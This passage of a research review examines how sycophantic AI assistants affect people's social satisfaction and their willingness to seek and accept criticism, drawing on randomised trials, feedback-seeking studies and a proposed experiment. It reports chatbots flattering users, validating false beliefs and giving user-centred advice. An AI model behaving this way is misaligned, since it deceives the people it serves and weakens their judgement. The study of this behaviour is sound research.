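| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | −0.18 to 0.12 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
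| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Every week, people separately rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group, on a seven-point scale. By the end, according to Ibrahim's team, people in that group were nearly as likely to consult the chatbot as they were to consult close friends and family.

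This difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick adjustment to a pleasant adviser than a gradual drift away from friends. It is also less certain than preregistered results usually are. The team had planned an analysis that let each person's answers change at their own rate over the three weeks, but reported a simpler one, which the preregistration allowed if the planned analysis ran into technical trouble. Simpler analyses of this kind can overstate a result's precision, and the adjusted p-value was already .034.

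### Less satisfied with other people

People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The team had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so another study would need to find the same difference before anyone could rely on it. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

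The result doesn't show that flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI. The question about satisfaction was in the weekly surveys, but the no-AI group filled in surveys only at the start and the end. The neutral chatbot might instead have raised people's satisfaction, perhaps by helping them think about their relationships more fairly.

Ibrahim's team favours a different explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

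That analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because researchers can't randomly assign how understood people feel. Someone who had a bad week with her husband will probably feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with her social life. She would strengthen the statistical link even if she never compared her husband with a chatbot.

The chatbot might also have turned people against those they were discussing. The team tested this in the additional study of 1,099 people, which found no effect on blame or perspective-taking. But each person in that study had only one conversation. The twelve conversations in the three-week study could still have had an effect, because the sycophantic chatbot's advice there was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice.

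If flattery raises people's standards for being understood, it could affect how a writer takes her editor's letter. Her AI assistant always seems to grasp what she meant to do in the opening, while the editor needs an explanation. The writer might decide that the editor misunderstood the book, when the editor understood it and found it slow. But the study asked about social life in general, and people may not expect an editor to understand them the way a friend would.

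### Flattery or a lack of challenge?

After their conversations, people in the sycophantic group were more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more than those in the neutral group. Cheng's experiments couldn't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. In the three-week study, most of the difference between the sycophantic and challenging groups seems to have come from the challenge.

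The second study complicates this a little, because participants rated the sycophantic chatbot better than the neutral one at giving them confidence and clarity about what to do (d = 0.39). But they were rating the chatbot's support, and people can credit an adviser with boosting their confidence when they were already confident.

If the main problem is a lack of challenge, replacing a flattering assistant with a neutral one would do little to make users question themselves. When her editor's letter arrived, a writer whose assistant had neither praised nor criticised her opening would probably be about as sure of it as one whose assistant had praised it.

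The sycophantic group reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than either of the other chatbot groups. Such intentions often lead to action, judging by a trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). A representative British sample talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% reported following its advice. In a comparison group who had only chatted about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice, which suggests that people count some fairly trivial things as following advice. The personal advice made no lasting difference to well-being compared with the chat about hobbies.

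### What the missing effects rule out

Intellectual humility is the main outcome closest to tolerance for criticism, because people have to accept that they may be wrong before they can believe a critic. The interval for the effect on humility runs from −0.14 to 0.16, so three weeks of flattery probably didn't reduce it by as much as 0.2, at least compared with three weeks of neutral advice.

A null result would mean little if people's humility scores hardly ever changed. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) suggests that they can change. In that experiment, 400 people had either an unrelated conversation or one in which an AI taught them about the limits of knowledge and asked them to apply the idea to various situations. The conversation was openly about humility, so some people may have learned from it which answers sounded humble,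 which they wouldn't learn from flattery.

Humility scores, like those from most questionnaires about openness, are also a weak guide to how someone responds to a specific criticism. A writer can sincerely agree that she is often wrong and still think her editor is wrong about her current book.

The result for self-ratings is less reassuring. The upper end of the interval is 0.21, so people in the sycophantic group may have come to rate themselves slightly higher relative to the average person. They also showed a weak tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but the evidence (p = .080) is too weak to count as a finding. That comparison may matter more for criticism, because a writer who thinks she has better judgement than her editor has a reason to ignore her editor's criticism.

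In Rathje's experiments, by contrast, a single sycophantic conversation about politics raised people's self-ratings. The effect may fade quickly or depend on the topic. Someone who is told that her points about gun control are excellent has some reason to think she is clever, but being told that it is reasonable to end a friendship says nothing about her abilities. Because the chatbots in the three-week study discussed people's decisions and habits, the study is a poor guide to what happens when an assistant praises someone's work. A year of hearing that one's chapters are superb could affect self-ratings much more.

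The study also can't rule out small effects that build up. An experiment of this size would probably miss a drop in humility of 0.1 standard deviations caused by three weeks of flattery. If the drop continued at that rate for a year, it would reach 1.7 standard deviations, which would be enormous. Such steady growth is unlikely, since most of the ratings people gave after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and only the feeling that the chatbot understood them increased. But three weeks is a short period from which to predict a year, and Ibrahim's team leaves open whether the effects would grow or level off.

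The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, so we can't tell from it whether the differences would have lasted once people stopped using the chatbots. Participants could presumably use other assistants during the study, and those would have flattered people in all the groups, making the differences between groups smaller.

The team found no sign that the main effects of flattery were stronger in people who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable or had trusted AI advice more beforehand. They did not check whether self-esteem made a difference, though self-verification theory suggests it should.

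### Choosing between the three

In the final study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to explain their choice by saying the chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

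Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite its objectivity as a reason. Cheng's participants called the flattering AI objective about as often as the critical one, perhaps because each participant used only one. Trying three chatbots in a row probably makes it easier to notice that one agrees with everything. Even so, more than half of the people who tried all three preferred the sycophantic one.

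They chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, so their preference may not last. Longer trials of other chatbots suggest that such a preference can weaken.

### Weeks with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested warmth rather than agreement. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions and talked about themselves. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

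On the first day, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They were most drawn to moderate friendliness throughout. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants likewise found an ordinary chatbot more enjoyable than an extra-sycophantic one.

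People became more attached to the friendly versions even as they enjoyed them less. Compared with people who had a cold version, they felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Overall, 23% of participants came to miss their chatbot more while liking it less. If flattery works the same way, a writer could get bored with her assistant's praise and still find it hard to do without.

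In other ways, flattery and friendliness may have different effects. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the weeks passed, particularly with the friendly versions. In the three-week study of flattery, people felt more understood over time, particularly with the sycophantic chatbot. The trials used different models, questions and topics, so the contrast could have several causes. One may be that people tire of a chatbot's jokes and enthusiasm sooner than of its agreement.

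Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. These results are consistent with the lower satisfaction in the flattery study, because someone can have as many friends as before and enjoy their company slightly less.

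*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found little difference between kinds of chatbot use. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text or with one of two voices, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use did not differ significantly between these conditions. Since the trial only compared ways of using a chatbot, it can't show whether using one at all affects these outcomes.

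### Asking people for advice, or asking AI

Two trials from autumn 2026 looked more directly at whether AI takes the place of other people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another group's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

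After five days, people in the first two groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had at the start, but people whose chatbot had a profile of them did not. Critics of flattering AI worry about a similar spillover, since people who are less comfortable asking others for advice would presumably hear less of what those others think. However, the trial tested personalisation rather than flattery. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the decline might have come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice.

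The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. At the end of the trial, people whose chatbot had a profile of them were more comfortable consulting experts than people whose chatbot had no profile (d = 0.29). The difference in comfort with consulting friends was similar but not quite significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person. If so, a flattering assistant that seemed less human might do less to replace human critics, but the trial didn't test this.

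In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 AI sites with a browser extension. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

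During the two weeks, people who had given up AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group and saw more people in person. Their satisfaction with their social interactions also rose by 0.14 standard deviations more, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

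More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have made the groups less comparable, but the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of flattery from other effects of using an assistant, because people who give up AI lose its quick answers as well as its praise, and no longer spend hours typing to it.

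The participants' comments point to those practical uses. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A colleague who helps a writer with one paragraph may also mention that the chapter is too long, so even an assistant that never flattered anyone could reduce how much criticism its users hear by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. The trial recorded how many people its participants saw, but not whether those people criticised them.

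## Do flattered people stop asking for criticism?

A writer who stops asking for criticism may hear less of it, even if she can still take it as well as before. A researcher who tested her reaction to a harsh review would find nothing wrong, though the writer might be missing most of the comments that could improve her book.

Organisational psychologists have studied how people seek feedback since 1983, when Ashford and Cummings pointed out that employees go looking for their managers' comments as well as waiting for them. In their account, people weigh the value of feedback, which can help them do better or show them where they stand, against the effort of getting it, the embarrassment of appearing not to know, and the hurt of hearing something bad about themselves.

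Suppose the writer values her editor's comments at 8 and puts the total cost of asking for them at 6:

8 − 6 = 2

She asks, because the result is positive. Now suppose an assistant has commented on the same chapter, and she feels she has already learned 5 of the 8 points' worth. The editor's comments would add only 3:

3 − 6 = −3

People flattered by an AI assistant may stop asking for criticism even if it would hurt them no more than before. This can happen even when the assistant's comments are inaccurate, as long as people think they have learned what they needed to know. In one of Ibrahim's experiments, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough.

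### Who seeks feedback at work

*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 69 articles on feedback seeking at work. It included only studies of how often people actually sought feedback, because people often don't act on their intentions or stated preferences. The correlations below are adjusted for unreliable measurement.

| | Correlation with seeking feedback | Samples |
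|---|---|---|
| Seeing feedback as valuable | 0.44 | 8 |
| Seeing feedback as costly | −0.17 | 10 |
| Receiving frequent positive feedback | 0.23 | 4 |
| Receiving frequent negative feedback | 0.26 | 3 |
| Confidence in one's ability to do the job | 0.21 | 5 |
| Self-esteem | 0.04 | 4 |
| Uncertainty | −0.12 | 3 |
| Years in the organisation | −0.19 | 11 |
| Job performance | 0.07 | 11 |

The top two rows support the cost-and-value account, though value seems to matter more than cost. Cost made a difference to how much people asked for feedback directly (−0.25), but not to how much they watched for clues in other people's behaviour (−0.01), which is less embarrassing. A writer watches for such clues when she notices that her editor took a day to reply about one chapter and a month about the next.

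Employees who received more praise sought more feedback, which seems to contradict the worry about flattery. But those who received more criticism also sought more, so the explanation may be that people who ask often hear more of both. (The text of the paper gives the correlation for negative feedback as 0.46, but that figure matches a single study of direct asking.)

These studies also counted requests for feedback of any kind, so the counts don't show whether people wanted criticism or praise. Anseel and colleagues suggest that praise may tempt people to seek more feedback because they expect to enjoy it. Flattery could therefore lead a writer to ask about her work more often but sincerely invite criticism less often. Some people with low self-views may ask for criticism to confirm what they already think of themselves.

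In the meta-analysis, uncertain employees sought slightly less feedback than others, which gives little support to the idea that flattery reduces feedback seeking by removing doubt. Feedback seeking was also only weakly linked to job performance, though struggling employees may ask more often, which would hide any benefit.

### Choosing between agreement and disagreement

Research on selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that supports one's existing views, comes closer to the choice between praise and criticism. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, half supporting their position and half challenging it.

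*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 300 groups of participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views (d = 0.36). Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

The preference varied a good deal with the circumstances. In this table, a negative number means that people preferred information that challenged them.

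| Circumstances | Preference for agreeable information (d) |
|---|---|
| People had just met support for their view | 0.16 |
| People had met neither support nor challenge | 0.38 |
| People had just met a challenge | 0.27 |
| High confidence in the view | 0.23 |
| Low confidence in the view | 0.45 |
| The issue involved lasting personal values | 0.51 |
| The issue did not involve such values | 0.24 |
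| Agreeable information was more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Challenging information was more useful for the task | −0.39 |

The first rows suggest that support could make people more willing to look at criticism, perhaps because they feel less need to defend themselves. Frey tested this directly in an experiment published in 1981. Participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, read some information about it, and then chose more to read. Those who had first read opposing information preferred agreeable information afterwards (0.54 and 0.44 in two versions of the experiment), while those who had first read supporting information did not (−0.23 and −0.04). Mood may matter too. In a 2006 experiment by Jonas and colleagues, the preference for agreeable information was 0.26 in people in a good mood, 0.64 in a neutral mood and 0.89 in a bad one.

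The average effects of support and confidence are uncertain. They were statistically significant when Hart and colleagues assumed all the studies estimated the same effect, but not when they allowed the true effect to differ between studies. The effects of personal values and usefulness were significant under both assumptions.

Most of the experiments also concerned issues such as politics or business decisions, and people may respond differently to bad news about themselves. In a 1972 experiment by Micucci, people who had received negative feedback about themselves strongly preferred agreeable information (1.04). Those who had received positive feedback leaned slightly towards challenging information (−0.30), but so did a group in between (−0.29). The negative feedback seems to have made people avoid challenges, while the positive feedback didn't make them more open. *When freedom of choice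 leads to bias* tentatively concludes that people facing a health threat also tended to choose reassuring information, possibly even when it contradicted their own opinion. If this applies to writing, the writer will be least likely to look for a second honest opinion just after her editor's letter arrives.

More encouragingly, people preferred challenging information when it was more useful for what they had to do next, such as preparing for a debate. This finding comes from only 11 groups, but everyday behaviour fits it. Albarracín gives the example of buyers who love a house and still pay for an inspection. Likewise, a writer about to send her novel to ten agents has good reason to ask what they might dislike, even if she would rather hear that it is ready.

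### When asking costs almost nothing

An assistant removes most of the drawbacks of asking for feedback that Ashford and Cummings described. It replies in seconds, and the writer doesn't have to show a bad draft to anyone whose opinion of her matters. Criticism can still hurt, but she can read it alone and close the window. People ask directly less often when they think asking has these drawbacks, so they should ask an assistant more often than they would ask an editor.

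Senior people might benefit most from being able to ask an AI for feedback. Employees who had been in an organisation for longer sought less feedback, and Anseel and colleagues suggest this is partly because coworkers expect them to know their job already. A novelist with six published books may be too embarrassed to ask a friend whether her dialogue works, but she can ask an assistant.

An assistant makes comfort as easy to get as criticism, so easier access alone doesn't determine which she will ask for. Another experiment that Frey published in 1981 provides a little evidence. Participants predicted their own IQ, received a made-up score lower than their prediction, and chose information to read. Some faced a cost for the information, while others got it free.

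| Made-up score below prediction | Preference for agreeable information when it had a cost (d) | Preference when it was free (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 15 points | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 25 points | 0.64 | −0.25 |
| 33 points | 0.62 | −0.18 |

After the two largest disappointments, people preferred agreeable information if it had a cost but slightly preferred disagreeable information if it was free. That would be good news about AI assistants, since a writer who rates her work far higher than her editor does is in a similar position. But this is one old experiment, and making the information free made no such difference for people who had missed their prediction by 15 points.

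People ask more often for feedback from sources they find credible (0.22 for direct asking), so a writer who notices that her assistant praises everything may stop asking it for criticism. She could instead ask it to be strict, since models flattered much less when Pulipaka and colleagues told them to put accuracy first.

Many people may not want criticism, since participants in Ibrahim's and in Hall and Hart's experiments tended to prefer validating chatbots. A chatbot's friendly manner could also lead people to ask it questions they would otherwise ask other people. Employees who get on well with their manager ask for feedback more often (0.43 for direct asking, in three samples), and most AI assistants are easy to get on with.

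### What users ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper, classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard. Requests to edit or critique text the user supplied made up 10.6% of messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. People therefore ask ChatGPT about their writing much more often than about their quarrels, but most experiments on sycophancy have used quarrels or opinions.

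These figures don't show how often people want criticism, because "fix the commas" and "tell me why this chapter fails" fall into the same category. Nobody seems to have published a separate count of requests for criticism. A user who asks only for corrected commas may not learn that the scene is dull.

### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Claude models rated the conversations. In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

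Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software.

In conversations that could moderately or severely distort a user's view of reality, the most common problem was Claude validating what the user already believed. Users typically asked for that validation and built on it, and they rarely tested whether the belief was true. This shows that some people use an assistant to avoid disagreement, but not how common the habit is, because the researchers were describing conversations they had already identified as problematic.

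The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But users gave a thumbs-up far less often when they had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, which suggests they disliked the harm once they noticed it.

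This approval is weak evidence that people give criticism lower ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Their scale also counts ordinary sycophancy as mild, so a conversation in which the assistant only overpraised a chapter might not be in the group with higher approval. To find out whether writers rate honest criticism lower, researchers would have to randomly assign candid or flattering comments to similar writers and compare the ratings.

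The team also studied single conversations rather than following the same people over time, so it couldn't see whether a user who approved of a flattering answer later asked a friend for a blunt opinion. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether users had changed or different users had started leaving ratings. Tahseen (2026), in *When AI Colludes*, adds that people who leave ratings are probably not typical. She concludes that users reward some conversations that could distort their view of reality, but she doesn't conclude that those conversations demonstrably misled them.

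Tahseen, who works in psychiatry, compares such conversations to collusion, a clinician's mistake of accepting an unreliable account without checking it. The same problem affects advice about quarrels, where even an assistant that isn't sycophantic could miss a fault the user left out.

### Learning from friction

If people do ask one another for less criticism, they may eventually become worse at taking it. The psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* on Cheng's experiments. She told Scientific American that friction with other people feels bad, "but we learn from it". A friend who objects to something you said shows you how it sounded and expects you to answer for it, and you can behave differently next time. Perry thinks that the more distorted feedback people get, the less they know how to get along with others.

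According to this argument, people who seek criticism also get practice at bearing and using it. A writer who hasn't shown her work to anyone for two years has had no chance to learn that harsh criticism stops hurting after a few days.

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may carry habits from talking to chatbots into conversations with one another, a related effect they call norm leakage. Talking to a chatbot is quick and has few consequences, since it complies at once and the user owes it nothing. A writer used to having every comment rephrased on demand might then expect the same from her editor and resent it when the editor argues back. The evidence for spillover so far is short-term, so norm leakage over years is still a hypothesis.

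Neither argument shows that more friction is always better, and Gunderson's data on children whose parents criticised them give some reason to doubt it. People probably learn more from a friend who explains what went wrong than from one who just gets angry.

One objection to Perry's comparison is that some people get little honest feedback from others anyway. A 1965 review by Freedman and Sears argued that people mostly encounter agreeable information because it surrounds them, whether or not they would choose it. The chief executives in Park's study had colleagues who exaggerated their compliments, and a writer's friends may do the same.

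Some people have hardly anyone besides an AI assistant to ask for criticism. Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of conversations in which users relied heavily on Claude showed a collapsed support system, meaning that other help was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. Some of these users may have rejected other people because they preferred Claude, but a single conversation can't show which came first.

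An assistant that is willing to disagree could challenge someone who has no other critic. This is a good reason for such a person to use an assistant, but it doesn't justify flattery, because nobody else is there to correct a flattering assistant.

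## Which studies are missing, and what does each theory predict they would find?

No study seems to have had an AI flatter people for months and then had another person criticise them. A simple model of expectations can illustrate what researchers should look for in such a study, though its numbers are invented.

Suppose comments on the writer's work range from −5 (damning) to +5 (glowing), and she always has some expectation, E, of how good the next one will be. Each new comment, F, moves her expectation part of the way towards it:

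E' = E + a(F − E)

Here E' is her new expectation, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly she learns. Criticism hurts in proportion to how far it falls below E.

If someone gets comments only from people, and those comments average +1, she comes to expect +1. A review of −2 is then 3 points below her expectation. Suppose she starts using an assistant whose comments average +4, and half the comments she gets come from it. Her expectation settles at +2.5, midway between the two averages, so the same review is 4.5 points below it and hurts 50% more. If nine in ten comments came from the assistant, she would expect +3.7, and the review would be 5.7 points below that.

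This could happen even if her opinion of her own work stayed the same, because E is what she expects to hear, not what she thinks she deserves. It could also happen if she discounted some of the flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned that sycophancy made ChatGPT's feedback hard to trust. A writer who treated each +4 as a +2 would come to expect 1.5, and the review would fall 3.5 points below that.

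All these figures apply only if she has a single expectation for everyone. If she has separate expectations for the assistant and for people, she still expects +1 from her editor. The review then falls 3 points short, as it did before, so the assistant's flattery doesn't affect her reaction to it.

### Does praise from one source change what people expect from another?

*Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (Will, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar model on 40 young adults in a brain scanner. The participants had posted online profiles and believed that 184 strangers had judged them. In fact, a computer generated the verdicts. It divided the strangers into four groups that approved of participants 85%, 70%, 30% or 15% of the time. Before each verdict, participants saw which group the stranger belonged to and predicted whether the stranger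 liked them. After every two or three verdicts, they rated how good they felt about themselves.

Participants distinguished between the groups, predicting approval 95% of the time from the friendliest and 13% from the harshest. Disapproval lowered their self-esteem most when it came from the friendliest group. By analogy, a rare criticism from the writer's AI assistant would hurt a good deal, while her editor's letter would hurt no more than usual.

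However, colour codes made the groups easy to tell apart, and participants had learned the groups' ranking beforehand. The team also didn't test a version of the model in which approval from one group raises expectations of the others. Expectations mattered less than the verdicts themselves. Changes in self-esteem correlated at 0.18 with whether the verdict was favourable, but only at −0.06 with expectations once the team had accounted for the verdict.

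The experiment suggests that the effect could appear quickly and fade slowly. The average learning rate, a, was 0.04. At that rate, an expectation moves halfway to its new level after 17 comments and 90% of the way after 56. A writer who got ten comments a day from the assistant would make most of the change within a week. If she then gave up the assistant and got one comment a week from people, her expectation would take more than a year to fall 90% of the way back. These timings are speculative, because learning rates varied widely and a stranger's thumbs-down is very different from an editor's letter.

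Other studies support the idea that disappointment matters, but disagree on the details. In the gambling experiments in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error*, people's mood depended more on the gap between their actual and expected winnings than on the expected winnings themselves. *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval* compared new models using data from the strangers task and concluded that people respond to whether approval is rising or falling. If so, steady praise would soon stop making the writer feel better, and her editor's letter would hurt because it looked like the start of a decline.

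Evidence on whether expectations spread is mixed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026), people spent five minutes talking about their emotions with either an AI or a human stranger, which changed their beliefs about that kind of partner. For example, people who had talked to a stranger came to think of human partners in general as much less judgmental (d = 1.02). This suggests that people form expectations about kinds of partner. *Trust over repeated interactions* likewise found that people generalise from one partner to that partner's ethnic group. A writer might therefore generalise from one editor to all editors, but generalising from a chatbot to an editor is a bigger step.

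Some effects of talking to a chatbot do seem to carry over to dealings with people. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot affected how people behaved in a later discussion with another person. Those who had used an agreeable chatbot seem to have picked up its agreeable manner. In one experiment by Ibrahim's team, flattered people expected to need more effort to make someone close understand them. This effect was larger for friends and family (d = 0.21) than in the whole sample, which also included romantic partners.

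A partial spread may be the most realistic assumption. If the writer's expectation of her editor rose by a fifth of the full 1.5 points, to 1.3, the review would fall 3.3 points short of it. The review would hurt 10% more than before, and only a large trial could detect that difference.

### What each theory predicts

The table compares a writer whose assistant has overpraised her work for a year with a writer whose assistant has been neutral. The theories mostly come from research on single comments or short experiments, so all the predictions are extrapolations.

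| Theory | Seeking criticism | Believing it | Bearing it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback intervention theory | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Worse | Less, mainly on hard tasks |
| Self-verification, if she believes the praise | Less | Less | Worse | Less |
| Mindset theory, if the praise is for talent | Less | No change | Worse | Less |
| Self-affirmation, if the praise makes her secure | More | More | Better | More |
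| Expectation model, one shared expectation | More at first | No prediction | Worse | No prediction |
| Expectation model, separate expectations | No change | No prediction | No change | No prediction |
| Main conflict | Self-affirmation and shared expectations against self-verification and mindset | Self-verification against mindset and self-affirmation | Self-affirmation against most others | Self-affirmation against the first three |

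The expectation model predicts that a writer who has come to expect praise from everyone will be keen to show her work to an editor, at least until the first disappointment. A researcher who counted only how often the writer asked for comments might conclude that flattery had made her more open to criticism.

Mindset theory and self-verification theory make similar predictions, except about whether a flattered writer would believe a critical review. Mueller and Dweck's groups accepted the bad news about equally, so mindset theory gives no reason to expect the writer to dispute the review, but self-verification theory does, because the review contradicts her new opinion of herself. If flattered writers rated a review as accurate as other writers did but made fewer changes, that would favour mindset theory.

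Self-affirmation theory and self-verification theory make conflicting predictions in every column, but the self-affirmation prediction may not apply to the flattering assistant. In Sivanathan's experiment, people became more defensive when they were praised for the ability that bad news had called into question. Self-affirmation theory therefore predicts more clearly that an assistant that is warm towards the writer and candid about her work should leave her more open to criticism than a neutral one does.

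The theories also disagree about who would change most.

| Theory | People with high self-views | People with low self-views |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback intervention theory | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Self-verification | More harm, because they believe the praise | Little change, because they discount it |
| Mindset theory | Harm | Similar harm |
| Self-affirmation | Small benefit, because they are already secure | Larger benefit |
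| Expectation model | Expectations rise further | Expectations rise less, but each point of disappointment hurts more |

The last row draws on *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* (2020). Will, Moutoussis and colleagues gave the strangers task to 30 people from the bottom tenth of self-esteem scores in a large sample and 31 from the top tenth. Those with low self-esteem kept expecting strangers to dislike them and changed this expectation less in response to feedback. Their feelings of self-worth also rose and fell more with each verdict.

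These differences could easily mislead a researcher. Suppose flattery raises a confident writer's expectation from 1 to 2.5 but an insecure writer's only from 1 to 1.5, and each point of disappointment hurts the insecure writer 1.5 times as much. A review of −2 would then cause the insecure writer 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 units of hurt and the confident writer 4.5. Without flattery, the same review would have caused the insecure writer 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 units and the confident writer 3. Flattery therefore added only 0.75 units for the insecure writer and 1.5 for the confident one, even though the insecure writer was hurt more overall. To measure flattery's effect, researchers need to compare each kind of writer with similar writers who weren't flattered.

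### Trials already registered

The nearest registered trials won't resolve these conflicts. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) planned a single session in which 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answer to each. When participants are wrong, the AI agrees with them 45% of the time in one version and 25% in another. Participants also predict how well they will do on ten final questions, which should show whether a more agreeable AI makes people overconfident. The results would be relevant to people's beliefs about their own performance, but the study doesn't test their tolerance for criticism because nobody criticises them.

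Other trials run for longer but measure different things. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to have French participants hold personal conversations with an AI every day for 28 days, and to measure loneliness and well-being. In *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, Huang, Qie and Sun (2025) planned a trial of an AI companion for elderly people, with more than 400 participants overall. They assign whole villages so that they can detect spillovers, which presumably means effects on neighbours, not on how people take feedback.

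### A trial that could test the predictions

A better trial would recruit people who write regularly and randomly assign them to four groups for 6 to 12 months:

- A sycophantic assistant overpraises their work and softens or omits its faults.
- A neutral assistant reports what works and what doesn't, with no praise or sympathy.
- A warm but candid assistant reports the same faults as the neutral one, and is kind about them.
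- A usual-use group keeps whatever assistants its members already have.

The sycophantic and warm assistants are both pleasant, so comparing them would show the effect of dishonesty. Comparing the warm and neutral assistants would show the effect of kindness. The usual-use group would show how the assigned assistants compare with ordinary life, but not with life without AI, since most consumer assistants flatter too. All three assigned assistants should use the same model, and the researchers should run it themselves, because a company might change or withdraw a commercial model during the study.

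The criticism should come from a person. Before the trial starts and after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, each participant would write a short story and receive a letter from an editor who doesn't know which assistant the participant has. Every letter would cover two real strengths and three real faults, with a suggested fix for each fault and a score out of 10.

A study could separate lower tolerance from inflated self-ratings by having several editors each score a participant's story in a letter. In some rounds, participants would receive the letter whose score was closest to two points below their own rating, so that everyone faced about the same gap with real scores. In other rounds, they would receive a random letter. If flattered participants reacted worse than unflattered ones only to the random letters, inflated self-ratings would be the likely cause. If they reacted worse to both kinds,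 they had probably become less tolerant.

In one round, half of each group could get a letter from an AI they had never used, in the same format as the editor's. If people keep separate expectations for AI and humans, flattery should make criticism hurt more when it comes from the AI but not when it comes from the editor.

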